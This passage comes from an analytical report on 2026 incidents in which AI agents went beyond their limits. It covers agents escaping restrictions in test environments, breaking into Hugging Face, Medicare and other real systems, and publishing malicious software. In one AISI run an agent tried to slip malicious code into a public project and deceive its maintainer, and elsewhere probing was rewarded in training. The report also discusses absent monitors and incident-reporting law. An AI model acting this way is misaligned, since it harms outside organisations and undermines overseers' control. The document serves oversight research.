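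The leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. How quickly an organisation detects a failure therefore depends on how it passes on what its staff have seen, as well as on its monitors. OpenAI took nine days to discover the breach, but by then about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents break their restrictions.

The test lacked several safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public models, including safety classifiers, a system that automatically reviews agents' actions, and ChatGPT's standard instructions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. In the value formula, this corresponds to a safeguard that prevents over 99% of failures, though only on this one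 very provocative test.

The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors while investigating this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the claim overstates how well monitoring would have worked on a failure nobody had seen before.

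The agents' behaviour was concentrated in the hardest tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is some of the best available evidence that severe failures cluster in unusual sessions.

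Axios, citing OpenAI's technical report, says that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment when their tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the later failure. If so, many failures in training that each did little harm made the severe one more likely.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

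### Test runs that nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own security tests. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six, Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April.

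All six runs took place in or through test environments provided by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills. Claude had to find hidden information in a simulated network and was told it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. It treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software it had published ran on 15 real computers. The usual classifiers and monitoring were off, although the models had their normal safety training.

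This was the reverse of the usual evaluation-awareness problem, and the three models reacted differently as signs emerged that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually concluded that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped when it realised the target had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents can't show whether newer models behave better.

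Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. When Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and all three incidents by the second. The earliest incident still went undetected for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened, and almost all of that time passed before anyone started looking. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

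Google's case also came from a test run by Irregular. In May, its Gemini model accessed systems at three companies, treating them as part of an exercise, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google says it detected the incidents in July and that Gemini stopped its attempts by itself each time. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, so it isn't clear who noticed first. Google confirmed the events only in September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. The company said the incidents didn't require public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately worked.

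*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and says it told all four companies in late July. Anthropic gives a somewhat different account, saying it found its own incidents and notified Irregular on July 27. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it two days later. Anyone who read only the first announcement would have thought the problem affected one developer, but a shared test environment had exposed four.

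### The Medicare files

The agent that broke into an Australian government portal had a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved both public and non-public files there on June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia.

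The agent ran without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material as aggregate statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so detection took 54 days. It found the case in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 30 days to notify the Australian government and attributed this delay to validating and investigating the facts.

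On September 10, OpenAI emailed its notification to a mailbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said an investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

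The session resembles PocketOS more than it resembles a hacking test, because the task looked harmless until the agent met an obstacle.

### AISI's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident but discovered it much sooner. Between July 25 and 28, it ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

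AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse and given the agents internet access, both of which are common in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. But the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope.

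The failures were very unevenly spread between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As with other stress tests, the overall share of 10 in 122 (8%) isn't a rate for ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

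General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Detection took about three days at most. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the incident on August 3.

### Who noticed, and how soon

For each case, the table gives the detection delay and the time until the public learned of the failure. Both are counted from when the failure began, or from when the earliest one began if there were several.

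| Case | Session | Missing or failed safeguards | Discovered by | Detection delay | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Routine conversations | No test for sycophancy; OpenAI overruled testers' doubts | OpenAI, from early use and feedback | 3 days | About a week |
| Medicare | Routine research task in an internal test | Usual public safeguards absent | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | 54 days | 98 days |
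| Hugging Face | Hacking test | Isolation failed; production safeguards and reasoning monitors absent | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 5 days |
| Claude | Hacking tests | Isolation misconfigured; classifiers and monitoring off | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | About 3 to 4 months | About 3 to 4 months |
| Gemini | Hacking test | Unintended internet access | Google or Irregular | About 2 to 3 months | About 4 months |
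| AISI | Hacking test | Filters off and internet on by design; no live monitor for the runs | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | About 10 days |

AISI and OpenAI's GPT-4o team found their failures within days because somebody was watching network traffic or user feedback at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI's Medicare reviewers found theirs when they went back over old records, so the delay depended mainly on when the company decided to look. The severity of the failures doesn't explain these differences.

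The affected organisations did not reliably detect the intrusions. Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the one into its own systems, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact did not detect theirs. If these cases are typical, a developer that relies on victims to report intrusions will miss many of them.

The long delays also make it hard to tell whether such failures became more common in the summer of 2026. The incidents happened between April and July, but most became public from late July onwards. By then the Hugging Face breach had given other developers a reason to search for similar failures, so part of the apparent increase came from the searching.

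### How far the cases support the claim about rare sessions

Four of the six cases arose in hacking tests with safeguards off, misconfigured or both. These sessions were high-stakes and very different from ordinary use, which fits the claim that missing governance does the most damage in unusual sessions. Agents' discussions were also concentrated in unsolved ExploitGym tasks, which further supports the claim.

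But the models in the tests had fewer safeguards and harder tasks than in ordinary use and, in most cases, were told to attack something. An incident report therefore can't separate the effect of the missing safeguards from that of the task. OpenAI's 100-fold comparison partly separates them, because it used the same test with and without the usual ChatGPT software and instructions. Nobody has published a similar comparison for tasks like the one that led to the Medicare breach, where removing safeguards might matter more or less.

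Internal tests are also common. Anthropic had over 140,000 runs to review, and OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. Developers saw these sessions as routine, and staff had largely decided that they needed less protection because they were tests. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The cases therefore support closer governance of all internal testing, including its dull tasks, more clearly than a search for the few strangest sessions.

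The GPT-4o update, by contrast, was a failure in routine use, and every check on unusual and malicious use could have worked perfectly without preventing it. The published accounts don't show whether it did more or less total harm than the five agent incidents. The breaches have identifiable victims and a rough count of affected systems, but nobody knows how many people made a worse decision because ChatGPT agreed with them.

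### Which failures become public

The known cases depend on what people notice and report as well as on what goes wrong. A breach leaves traces on a server and gives an organisation a reason to complain, while a slightly misleading answer does neither and may even please the user. Newspapers are also far more likely to report that an agent hacked a government website than that one invented a deadline in a letter.

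This reporting bias could easily make the rarer kind of failure look more common. Suppose a breach by an agent has a 50% chance of becoming public, while a fault spread thinly across routine use has a 0.5% chance. On average, 10 breaches and 200 routine faults would then produce five known breaches and one known routine fault, which are the counts in the table. The percentages are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so the table's counts are very weak evidence of which kind is more common.

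Even dramatic incidents may stay private for months. In 2026, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. It added that AI developers still lack a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

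Google and OpenAI used different reasons for not announcing an incident, but both reasons left the decision with the company. A model that stops halfway through a break-in has done less harm, but knowing about the event still helps other developers who use the same test environment. Companies that publish more will appear to have more failures, so the public record is a poor basis for ranking developers by safety. Anthropic's three incidents are known in detail largely because the company searched its own records and published the results.

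### Incident-reporting duties

Laws can reduce this dependence on voluntary disclosure, but the current ones cover a fairly narrow range of failures.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

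The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the duty extends to an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face breach. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but it has postponed the main rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

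- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

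Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The final version of the act largely follows California's approach.

Most of the cases here would probably fall outside these definitions. Neither the Medicare breach nor Gemini's caused any known injury. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to California's fourth category, but OpenAI would first have to conclude that its agents had used deception and that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's definition includes indirect causes, so it might cover a sycophantic update that led someone to serious harm. Somebody would still have to connect the harm to the update, which is much harder than tracing a break-in.

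The deadlines also begin only when the developer discovers or identifies the incident. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, it could have cut the 30 days between discovery and notification to five, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI knew. A short deadline gives a developer a mild reason not to look closely for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring or a regular review of old runs.

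A report wouldn't necessarily inform the public either. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The summaries may show how many critical incidents developers have reported, but they won't include the ordinary errors that fall below the threshold. To cover those errors, a law would have to require regular estimates of how common they are, based on samples of real use. None of the incident-reporting duties in these three laws requires this.
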